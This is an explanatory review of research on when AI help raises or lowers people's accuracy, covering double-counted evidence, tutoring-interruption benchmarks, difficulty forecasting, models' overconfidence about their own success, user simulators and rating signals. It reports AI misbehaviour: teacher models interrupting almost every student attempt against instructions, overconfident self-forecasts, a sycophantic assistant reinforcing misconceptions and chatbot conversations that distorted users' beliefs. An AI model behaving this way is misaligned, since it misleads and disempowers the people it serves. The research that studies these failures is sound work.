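Accurate help can lower performance by making a person count some cues twice. Suppose the person has 100 equally informative cues and the AI has 30, of which the person already has 27. With help, those 27 count double, while the person's other 73 cues and the AI's 3 new ones count once. Because equally informative cues should get equal weight, the person becomes only as accurate as someone with 92 properly weighted cues. When the AI has few cues, each doubled cue reduces accuracy about as much as a new one increases it, so help does harm if the person already has more than half of the AI's cues. An AI with many more cues does less harm because it doubles most of the person's cues, which makes their weights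 more equal again, and adds more new ones.

At this overlap, an ideal user would give the AI with capability 0.3 a weight of 0.13 and score 76.1%. The advice could therefore raise the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point at best, but double-counting turned that gain into a loss of nearly a point.

For a person of this ability who fully trusts the AI, double-counting lowers performance by at most about 1.3 points, even if all of the AI's evidence is redundant. That is too small to explain the 18-point loss in the film experiment, where people gave up right answers to follow wrong advice.

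Kong and colleagues divide the combinations of capability and overlap into three regions by who is most accurate. This is the assisted person in the complementarity region, the unaided person in the impairment region, and the AI alone in the automation region. For someone who fully trusts the AI and ignores an overlap of 0.9, the impairment region extends to an AI capability of 0.8, and the automation region begins at about 1.07. At an overlap of 0.3, there is no impairment region, and the automation region begins at about 2.37. An ideal user always does at least as well as the unaided person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

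Less trust can protect people who ignore overlap. A weak AI harms them only if their trust exceeds 2(1 − s), where s is the overlap. This threshold is 0.2 at an overlap of 0.9. At that overlap, if trust is halved from 1 to 0.5, the AI starts to help at a capability of 0.6 instead of 0.8. But people who trust a strong AI less also make less use of its evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, the same reduction in trust means that the AI alone starts to outperform the assisted person at a capability of 1.41 instead of 1.62.

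### Estimates from real workers

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the smaller model Llama-3.1-8b. Their main estimates use 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of the workers, who first answered alone and then answered again after seeing a definite recommendation from the AI. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

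Estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. That was still enough for them to follow GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements. GPT-4o fell in the automation region because it scored 88.4% alone, while workers using it scored 85.1%. Llama-3.1-8b scored 78.7% alone and workers using it scored 79.5%. That difference was not statistically significant, and Kong and colleagues place the model on the boundary between complementarity and automation.

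Neither model reduced accuracy, so the data do not test the prediction that weak, redundant help does harm. With trust at 0.285, harm would require an overlap above about 0.86, even if workers ignored the overlap completely. The preferred estimates of overlap were only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. A second method gave 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses the order of the models but is still far below 0.86. The two methods' estimates of awareness differed even more, at 0.32 and 1. The data therefore reveal little about how well workers allowed for shared evidence, although both methods reject the hypothesis that they ignored it completely.

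The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, based on the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the weaker model, it did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, who could also read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. More trust in GPT-4o would have helped, but workers with Llama were already using information that the rule lacked.

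The model is far simpler than the task. It assumes two possible answers that are equally likely in advance, though the real questions had four. It also assumes that evidence follows a bell curve, that the AI communicates all of its evidence, and that the person knows their own ability and the AI's and combines the two sets of evidence with fixed weights. Language models do not literally draw cues from a pool, so the estimated overlap is better understood as the correlation between the AI's evidence and the person's. The impairment region does not depend on equal starting odds, however. Kong and colleagues prove that, for people who ignore overlap, unequal odds can enlarge the region but never shrink it.

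### When help replaces effort

The model also assumes that help doesn't change how many of their own cues the person examines. Suppose all 30 of the AI's cues are new to the person, who weighs all the cues perfectly. If the person still examines all 100 of their own cues, help raises the total to 130 and accuracy from 76.0% to 79.0%. But if help leads them to examine only 60, the total falls to 90 and accuracy to 74.9%.

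Cutting back like this can be reasonable for the person doing it. *Human-AI Complementarity* says overreliance is often a rational trade-off between the benefit of checking and the mental effort it takes. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Gérard Cachon argues that better AI makes the problem worse. When the AI is nearly always right, a careful review rarely finds an error, so an employer has to pay more to motivate careful reviewing. Experimental evidence also suggests that people make less effort when the AI is confident.

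### No safe rule for combining two forecasts

Someone who makes a full effort and weighs the advice by a sensible rule can still lose accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient has a disease, and both are calibrated, meaning that among the patients to whom they give 80%, 80% have it. Here are 100 patients:

| Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Patients with the disease |
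|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

If the person and the AI system each diagnose the disease whenever their own estimate is above 50%, each is right about 70 patients. Now suppose the person averages the two estimates. For the 20 patients on whom they disagree, the average is 60%, so the person diagnoses the disease in all 20 and is wrong every time. The person is then right about only 60 patients, fewer than either would be alone. Following whichever estimate is further from 50% gives the same result.

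Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that other rules have the same weakness. They consider every fixed rule that turns several forecasters' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, and call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster in any possible situation. Every reliable rule essentially always follows the same forecaster, except when another forecaster is certain, with an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. Automated line calls in tennis work roughly like this, with the machine taking over where it is certain.

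The theorem shows that every other rule fails in some situation, but not how often such situations arise. It is also compatible with the ideal user who never loses accuracy, because that user knows how the two forecasters' errors are related. In the example, someone with records of past disagreements would know that the disease was absent every time, so they could answer "no" whenever the two disagreed and be right for 80 patients. Peng and colleagues find that forecasts can be combined successfully if the forecasters' errors are independent, or if there is data on how their forecasts and the outcomes vary together. They recommend collecting the data, because nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI make independent errors.

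This also limits what an AI can infer from its own confidence. Answers that a calibrated AI gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time overall, but they may be right much less often when a competent person disagrees.

### A more accurate AI can help less

Amin and colleagues prove that the value of an AI's information to a particular person can be any multiple of its value on its own, from zero upwards. Training a stronger AI on the same sources need not reduce the overlap between what it knows and what the person knows. If the AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the share of its cues that the person already knows stays about the same as it learns more.

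Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology study, suggests in the Wharton discussion that a slightly weaker AI could help people more if it learned from information they don't have. The worked example supports this. For the person who scores 76.0% alone, an AI that also scores 76.0% raises accuracy to 76.6% at an overlap of 0.9. An AI that scores only 65.1% raises it to 77.5% at an overlap of 0.3, but lowers it to 75.1% at an overlap of 0.9. An AI's own accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether its uplift is positive or negative.

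## Estimating what the person would have done alone

To forecast uplift in a particular case, an AI system has to estimate the person's chance of succeeding alone. This estimate is useful even on its own, because that chance limits how much help can improve or worsen the result. If a student has a 95% chance of solving a problem alone, help can raise that chance by at most 5 points but could lower it by as much as 95. If the chance is 10%, help can raise it by up to 90 points and lower it by at most 10.

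A person's average score is only a rough guide to whether they would get a particular case right alone. The X-ray reader in the worked example gets 70 of 100 images right alone, but an assistant deciding whether to speak needs some idea of which 70. It can look at the task, since some images are easy for almost everyone, and at what the person has said and done so far, since a half-finished proof may already contain a mistake. It may also have a record of the person's earlier attempts. A teaching platform may hold hundreds of answers from each student, but a chatbot has no such record for a new user.

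### When models interrupt

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models use unfinished work when deciding whether to help. In its benchmark, INT-BENCH, one model plays a student and another plays a teacher. The student first tries a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. The teacher then reads this reasoning and can interrupt it once with a message, and the student continues from that point. Because the student has already answered alone, the researchers can compare that answer with the final one.

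The benchmark has 500 problems each in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The student was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On its own, it solved 70% of the mathematics problems, 45% of the debugging problems and 14% of the brain teasers. Four larger models served as teachers, and each went through every problem three times.

In the Standard condition, the teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and chose after each piece whether to wait or interrupt. In the Oracle condition, the teacher saw the whole attempt, the final answer and whether that answer was right, then decided whether to step in and at what point. Teachers had the correct solution in both conditions.

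Standard teachers interrupted 90% of attempts, on average when the student was only 18% of the way through. They also interrupted many attempts that would have succeeded:

| Teacher | Mathematics | Code debugging | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 96% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 74% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts in which the student would have solved the problem alone, and GPT-OSS-120B interrupted 100%. In the Oracle condition, the teachers interrupted fewer than 3% of such attempts and 54% of attempts overall.

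In the Standard condition, 25.5% of interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the Oracle condition, that second figure fell to 1.2%, mostly because the teacher left right answers alone and so had almost no chance to turn them wrong. Some of the changes from right to wrong may also have had nothing to do with the teacher's message, because the student's answers varied from run to run. A student restarted near the beginning might have reached a different answer without any message.

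Teo and colleagues report that Oracle interruptions produced a net gain of 30 right answers per hundred interruptions, compared with 20 in the Standard condition. But Standard teachers interrupted far more often, so across all the problems their help raised the student's accuracy by about 18 points, while the Oracle teachers' help raised it by about 16. The Oracle figure assumes that the 23% of interruptions the researchers had to exclude worked as well as the rest. Knowing how the student's attempt would end therefore reduced counterfactual harm without increasing uplift. None of the help made a significant difference when the student went on to a related problem.

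### The comparison with human teachers

The researchers also recruited 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, using the same recorded reasoning. Half worked in the Standard condition and half in the Oracle condition. About half of the 50 had no teaching experience.

In the Standard condition, people interrupted 74% of attempts, compared with 94% for the models on the same puzzles. People also waited longer, reading an average of 74% of the reasoning before stepping in, compared with 24% for the models. The models revealed the full solution in 14% of their messages, and people did so in 5% of theirs.

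The student would have solved six of the 30 puzzles alone. On these, people intervened 37% of the time in the Standard condition and 40% in the Oracle condition, while the models' rate fell from 72% to zero. The human figures come from only 30 attempts in each condition, but they suggest that people considered more than whether the student would fail. Even when they knew the answer was right, they sometimes pointed out a flawed step in reaching it or praised it, which the benchmark counts as an intervention just as it does a full solution.

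People had a lower rate in the Standard condition, but they had usually read three times as much of the attempt, so the lower rate doesn't show that they are better forecasters.

### Did the models lack a forecast?

The Oracle result suggests that the models would stay silent at the right times if they could identify them. If so, a better forecast of the student's unaided result would fix much of the problem. The other INT-BENCH evidence only partly supports this.

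The teachers faced no penalty for waiting, so a teacher that was unsure how the attempt would go had good reason to keep reading. GPT-5.2 usually interrupted at the first opportunity. In one puzzle, it gave away most of the solution after seeing only that the student had started to copy out the first word. When the researchers tried pieces of 300 characters on the debugging problems, it interrupted after 300 characters instead of 50. It still interrupted every attempt when told to intervene only if truly necessary. It seems to have interrupted more out of a habit of helping than because it misjudged how the attempt would go.

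Gemini 3 Flash did better with the same information in mathematics. It interrupted 13% of the attempts that would have succeeded and about 94% of those that would have failed, the latter estimated from its overall interruption rate. On average, it had read a little under half of the reasoning when it interrupted. The unfinished work therefore often contained enough evidence to tell the two groups apart, at least for a teacher that could compare it with the solution. Gemini was much worse at telling them apart on the debugging problems, where it interrupted 74% of the attempts that would have succeeded and about 90% of those that would have failed.

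*DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) offers another explanation for needless help: AI tutors learn from examples written by annotators who could see the correct answer, so stepping in always looked justified.

Teo and colleagues did not ask the teachers how likely the student was to succeed. Asking after each piece of text would help show whether poor forecasts led to the interruptions. If a teacher put the student's chances at 90% and interrupted anyway, its forecast was not the problem. Another experiment could give teachers an imperfect forecast, such as a 70% chance of success, and test whether they held back. The Oracle condition told them with certainty whether the student would succeed, which no real assistant can know. The Oracle teachers also read the whole attempt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the outcome from the effect of the extra reading.

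The setting was artificial in other ways. A simulated student doesn't get bored or offended, and its instructions were to incorporate whatever the teacher said. The teacher could speak only once, and doing so ended its part in the exercise. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant can ask how the work is going and then say nothing more.

Language models also appear to give heavy help outside simulations. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students on a university AI course. More than 95% of the replies explained the material or solved the problem. But these students had turned to the model for help, so we can't tell from this figure how many could have managed without it.

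### What models think people find hard

An assistant that has seen none of the person's work can still try to estimate how hard the task is for people in general. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to rate the difficulty of more than 4,000 exam questions, with the correct answers provided. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and both halves of the SAT, a US college admissions test. They compared these ratings with difficulty levels based on real test-takers.

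The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average across models was 0.28. It was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for the medical questions (0.13). The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.44.

More capable models were not reliably better at the task. The weakest models did very poorly, with Llama2-7B averaging 0.04, but GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4o at 0.40. The models' estimates matched one another better than they matched the human data, so the models seem to make similar errors about what people find hard. The more advanced models also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were.

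A model might instead treat the questions it gets wrong as hard for people, but this worked no better. For 70% of the medical questions that people found hardest, more than nine in ten of the models answered correctly. When Li and colleagues ranked questions by how many models failed them, the correlation with human difficulty was between 0.13 and 0.39, depending on the exam.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) shows one reason for the mismatch. The study compared GPT-4o with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o got 97% right when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87% when it had no entry at all, while the players did about equally well in both cases (42% and 41%). The overall levels are not comparable, because the players were racing to buzz in and could answer before the question had finished. The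 researchers did not ask GPT-4o to predict the players' results, so the study shows only that the questions GPT-4o finds difficult would be a poor guide to the ones the players find difficult.

Asking a model to imagine a weaker student doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues told models to answer as students of low, average or high ability, and the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the medical questions when playing a weak student. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings across these roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, but the researchers attribute the increase to random errors cancelling out.

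Simulating a whole class has worked better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models play many students of differing ability and estimated each question's difficulty from the pattern of their answers. For mathematics questions from a US national assessment, their best estimates had correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with real students' results, depending on the year group. Like Li and colleagues, they found that models judged difficulty poorly when asked directly. Even a good estimate of how a whole year group will do doesn't show which students will fail.

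### Using a person's record

Educational researchers have long tried to predict a student's next answer from their earlier ones, a task called knowledge tracing. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested in *FoundationalASSIST* whether language models could do this without special training. They gave four models the mathematics histories of 500 real school students, including the full questions and the students' own answers, and asked the models to predict whether each student would get a later question right.

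The researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so always predicting success would have been correct 51.3% of the time. The best model reached 56.2%. Having 400 earlier answers was no more useful than having 50.

Most of the models also overestimated how often students would answer correctly. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 85% of students' correct answers but only 13% of their failures. This is partly because the data count a student who asked for a hint as wrong, even if they then gave the right answer. But it is also consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that advanced models underestimate difficulty.

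This is further evidence that pessimistic forecasts are not why models help too much. A tutor that acted on Llama's predictions would leave most struggling students alone. The INT-BENCH teachers were different models doing a different task, so they may have been more pessimistic. But if they had shared Llama's optimism and acted on it, they would have interrupted too rarely.

Training on people's answers improves the predictions. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) trained small knowledge-tracing models on 512,000 answers from an online learning platform and tested them on 1,600 new students. The best model was correct 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a baseline that ignored the individual student. General language models without this training scored between 58.6% and 66.5%, excluding Llama-1B, which often failed to answer in the required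 format. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-1B on the students' answers, it reached 71.0%.

The language models in this test were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better. The trained models had seen other students' answers to the same questions, which a general assistant doesn't have when someone brings it a new problem. Even with that data, knowing the student's history improved accuracy by only about six points over ignoring it.

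In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict people's exact responses. They trained a small language model on the records of many learners, then trained a separate copy further on each person's record. For 30 chess players, these copies predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time. GPT-5.4, with the player's recent history in its prompt, did so 23% of the time.

An existing chess model called Maia2, trained on human games and given only the player's rating, scored 45%. Much of the improvement over GPT-5.4 may therefore come from learning how people play in general. In mathematics, where the task was to predict which of four answers a student chose, the trained copies scored 64% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. With only 15 students and 66 questions each, that gap could be due to chance.

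The estimate also depends on how the model is prompted. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACHIMI-II* that asking a model to play a student forces it to suppress what it knows, whereas asking what a particular student will do next lets it use that knowledge to spot likely mistakes. Their system first writes a description of the student from past answers, then predicts how the student will handle the current question, including any error. One student had done well on routine arithmetic but poorly on word problems. The system predicted that this student would make the common mistake of averaging the two speeds to find the average speed of a round trip. The real student got the question wrong, while all the role-playing versions solved it.

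On three sets of real exam and practice questions, the system's simulated answer and the real student's answer were both right or both wrong 75%, 61% and 63% of the time. For role-playing, the figures were at most 53%, 52% and 48%. But students answered 83% of the first set correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been more accurate than the system. On the other two sets, always predicting the more common outcome would have been accurate 57% and 61% of the time, only a few points below the system.

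The system was much better at judging students' overall ability. Its simulated scores ranked students in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of about 0.7, and came close to the real averages. These estimates would help an assistant decide how much support someone generally needs, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to interrupt them on a particular question.

### Tutoring systems that predict the need for help

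Tutoring software made narrower predictions of this kind well before language models became common. Some systems predict "wheel-spinning", in which a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it. Under a widely used definition, a student is wheel-spinning if they have not solved three problems correctly within ten attempts.

*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to predict, one step at a time, when students will have trouble using Deep Thought, a tutor that teaches university students to construct logical proofs. A statement can have many correct proofs, so the researchers could not simply label a step right or wrong. Instead, they used earlier students' work to estimate whether each step led towards a short proof.

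A step counted as needing help if it was both slow and inefficient, or if it came second or later in a run of quick, inefficient steps. A single quick, inefficient step did not count, because guessing and checking can be a sensible way to learn. By this definition, about a quarter of steps needed help.

The researchers then trained a model to predict, before each step, whether the student would need help. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen step that needed help than to one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the student's partial proof matched one in the records, the AUC was 0.83. When it didn't, the model relied on signs such as time spent and rules misapplied, and the AUC fell to 0.62. A general assistant will usually lack a matching record, because few of its users are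 working on a problem for which it has records from hundreds of students.

Maniktala and colleagues also tested the predictions in a course with 123 students. Everyone could ask for hints, but for a randomly chosen group the tutor also offered one whenever it predicted that they would need help with the next step. Among the 111 students who finished, this group took an average of 18 minutes on a later test without hints, compared with 29 for the others, and wrote shorter proofs. The two groups applied the rules with about the same accuracy.

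The group with predicted hints also received more hints, 34 per student compared with 14, so the benefit may have come from the number of hints as well as their timing. In the researchers' earlier data, among students given unsolicited hints at random moments, those who received more took longer on the final test, which suggests that timing mattered. But that is only a correlation, and no group in the new trial received the same number of hints at random moments.

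Even this predictor only approximates the human-alone baseline, because it was trained on the records of students who could ask for hints whenever they liked. Its predictions also become harder to check once the tutor uses them, because the tutor gives hints on the steps where the predictor indicates a student will struggle. The tutor would have to withhold some of those hints to find out how often the predictions are right.

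## Estimating what the person will do with help

To forecast uplift, a system also has to estimate how well the person will do once help is available. That depends on how well the person describes the problem, what the AI replies, and whether the person understands the reply and acts on it.

Models can state how confident they are in an answer, and an assistant could treat that figure as its forecast of the assisted outcome, T. But it estimates whether the AI is right, so it is a forecast of A, the AI-alone performance. Let q be the probability that the AI's reply is right, r the chance that the person ends up right after a right reply, and w the chance that they end up right after a wrong one. Then

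T = q·r + (1 − q)·w

Suppose 90% of the AI's replies are right (q) and a person ends up right after 30% of the wrong ones (w). A person who also ends up right after 80% of the right replies will score 75%, while one who does so after only 50% of them will score 48%. The AI is equally confident in both cases. The gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's score can be large, as it was in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

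### How well models predict their own success

Even q is hard for a model to estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models improved from one version to the next.

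In another experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many tasks. An assistant with similarly optimistic forecasts would help too often.

Starting the work doesn't reliably improve the forecast. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. They asked a separate copy of each model to predict success before the work began, and another to do so after inspecting the finished code. The AUC columns show how well the forecasts separated successes from failures:

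| Model | Predicted success, after inspection | Actual success | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the two AUC columns could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the inspecting copy's forecasts were optimistic because the code looked plausible. Telling the copy to look for bugs made its forecasts less optimistic.

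This kind of overconfidence can be partly fixed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction made the forecasts match the observed success rates almost exactly. But the correction lowers every forecast without changing their order, so the AUC stays at 0.58. Users would learn that about a third of the model's solutions work, but the forecasts would still give them little help in identifying which ones.

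Training can also improve the ordering. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at each step of a task how likely the attempt was to succeed, and rewarded it for matching the outcomes. Its AUC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three simulated environments. Some of this may reflect simple cues, because a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well in two of the three environments. Live tests showed that the model had mostly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. An assistant with this ability might predict that it will do badly on tax questions in general, but not that a particular conversation about tax is going wrong.

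Newer models may forecast their own success better than these did. But even a perfect forecast of q would leave r and w unknown.

### The same questions, alone and together

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how well an AI's own accuracy predicts the results of people who use it. Kong and colleagues later used its dataset to estimate trust and overlap. The dataset contains 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. The questions cover conceptual physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics.

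The researchers asked GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b each question 50 times, which gave a close estimate of how often each model got it right. In the main study, they recruited 650 paid workers, who each answered three questions alone and nine with one of the two models. Some had to answer alone before they could consult the AI, while others could consult it immediately. Workers couldn't paste the question into the chat, so they had to type their own version. They earned 10 cents for each right answer.

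When the researchers tested the models in the way many benchmarks do, by allowing only a single letter as the answer, the AI-alone score missed the joint score by an average of 21 percentage points. When they let the models answer freely, as a chatbot would, the average miss fell to 10 points. The table shows these free answers alongside the results of people who went straight to the AI (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

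| Subject | Model | H | A | T | T minus A | T minus H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 | −7 | +14 |
| High-school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 | −15 | +29 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 | −21 | +24 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 | −13 | +29 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 | +7 | +6 |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 | −2 | +5 |
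| High-school mathematics | Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 | −2 | +17 |
| College mathematics | Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 | +5 | +6 |
| Conceptual physics | Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 | +5 | +21 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 | +23 | −7 |

Predicting that people with help will score the same as the AI alone gives the right direction of uplift in nine of the ten rows, but the size is often badly wrong. On the moral questions, the predicted drop with Llama's help is 30 points. The actual drop was 7 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

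The gap between the models was also smaller in people's results than in the models' own scores. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, but 9 points among people who went straight to the AI and 5 among those who answered before using it.

For individual questions, the AI's own accuracy was a much weaker guide to people's accuracy when using it, with a correlation of about 0.45. If people had been exactly as accurate as the AI they used, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, even with so few human answers per question. The AI's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 or 0.27 with uplift, though random error probably lowers that figure because uplift is the difference in accuracy between two small samples of human answers. A formula that used both the AI's accuracy and people's unaided accuracy predicted people's accuracy with the AI better,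 with a correlation of 0.55 for people who answered first and 0.63 for people who didn't. The two solo scores together therefore accounted for at most about 40% of the variation between questions.

The transcripts help explain the rest. People asked something close to the original question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues also examined conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a different question or left out information that the model needed. So q in the formula depends on the user as well as the AI.

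Interaction sometimes helped as well. People using a model reached the right answer on some questions that the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had answered the person's version of the question correctly. People also corrected the models' mistakes, especially Llama's.

### How often help rescues and spoils answers

Among people who answered alone first, consulting the AI corrected 54% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. These rates can serve as a crude forecast. If p is the person's chance of being right alone, then

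uplift = 0.54·(1 − p) − 0.10·p

The average gain from help is zero when p, the person's chance of being right alone, is about 84%. Someone with a 50% chance would gain 22 points on average, and someone with a 95% chance would lose about 7.

The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same for every question and person, which is unlikely. Questions that people find easy may also be easy for the AI, so the AI might spoil fewer of those answers. People who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently. Still, the formula shows why an assistant needs some estimate of how well the person would do alone, even if it knows how people usually respond to its help.

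### Simulating the person

Another way to forecast T is to have a language model play the user. Chang and colleagues told GPT-4o to consult an AI system about a question from the study. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages and submitted an answer once the conversation had settled the question. The researchers then fine-tuned this user simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

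They measured how well each method's predicted accuracy correlated with the accuracy of real people using the AI:

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, single letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| AI alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator from earlier research | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| New simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| New simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

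Before fine-tuning, the new simulator was less useful than testing the AI by itself. After fine-tuning, it was the best method for both models, although its advantage for Llama was only 0.04. Its predictions for individual questions were still off by an average of 15 points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama.

The simulator was tested on new questions, but the subject areas, people and AI systems were the same as in training, so the results don't show how it would do with a new model or a different kind of task. The simulator also predicts how a group of people will do on a question, whereas an assistant in a conversation has to forecast the result for one person.

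Before fine-tuning, the simulator didn't reproduce people's mistakes, so it predicted perfect accuracy on far more questions than real users achieved. One likely reason is that a capable model tends to use its own knowledge even when simulating someone who lacks it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) describes a GPT simulator that was assigned an opinion but sometimes corrected it. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether the assistant disagreed with it. Instructions that limited its knowledge made it respond more like a real user when challenged.

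Simulated users are also easier to help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the customer-service AI made mistakes. The AI succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

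More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, but it then resembled people less overall. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user shifted an AI's success rate by almost 9 points, so an uplift estimate of a few points could depend entirely on the choice of simulator.

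### Acceptance, thanks, ratings and return visits

An assistant in everyday use also gets reactions from real people, who may accept its suggestions, thank it, rate it or come back the next day. None of these reactions directly measures uplift. People can only guess how they would have done without help, and the developers in METR's trial guessed wrong.

Acceptance shows only that the person used the help. If the X-ray reader in the worked example changed 25 answers to match the AI's, the system would record 25 acceptances, although 15 of the changes corrected an error and 10 introduced one. Some code-suggestion systems nevertheless use acceptance to learn when to offer a suggestion. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices debugged machine-learning programs with AI help. A highly sycophantic assistant, which readily agreed with its users, reinforced their misconceptions.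 These users relied on it too much and did poorly, but most did not notice its sycophancy.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ratings. It used automated classifiers to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential" on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. These conversations could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Examples include the AI confirming a user's theory that they are being persecuted and writing every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

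Severe cases were rare. In a summary of the research, Anthropic says the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. That figure comes from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

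The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent messages the AI wrote and regretted it straight away. But approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

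The drop in approval is partly a result of the method, because the signs used to identify harm often included expressions of regret. It still suggests that feedback is more informative after people have seen the consequences, provided they recognise the harm. People who come to believe something false may not recognise it, and some users who adopted conspiracy theories thanked the AI for opening their eyes.

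These ratings can't show that the conversations left people worse off than they would have been without them. People who choose to rate a conversation are not typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The researchers also had no ratings of the replies the AI might have given instead.

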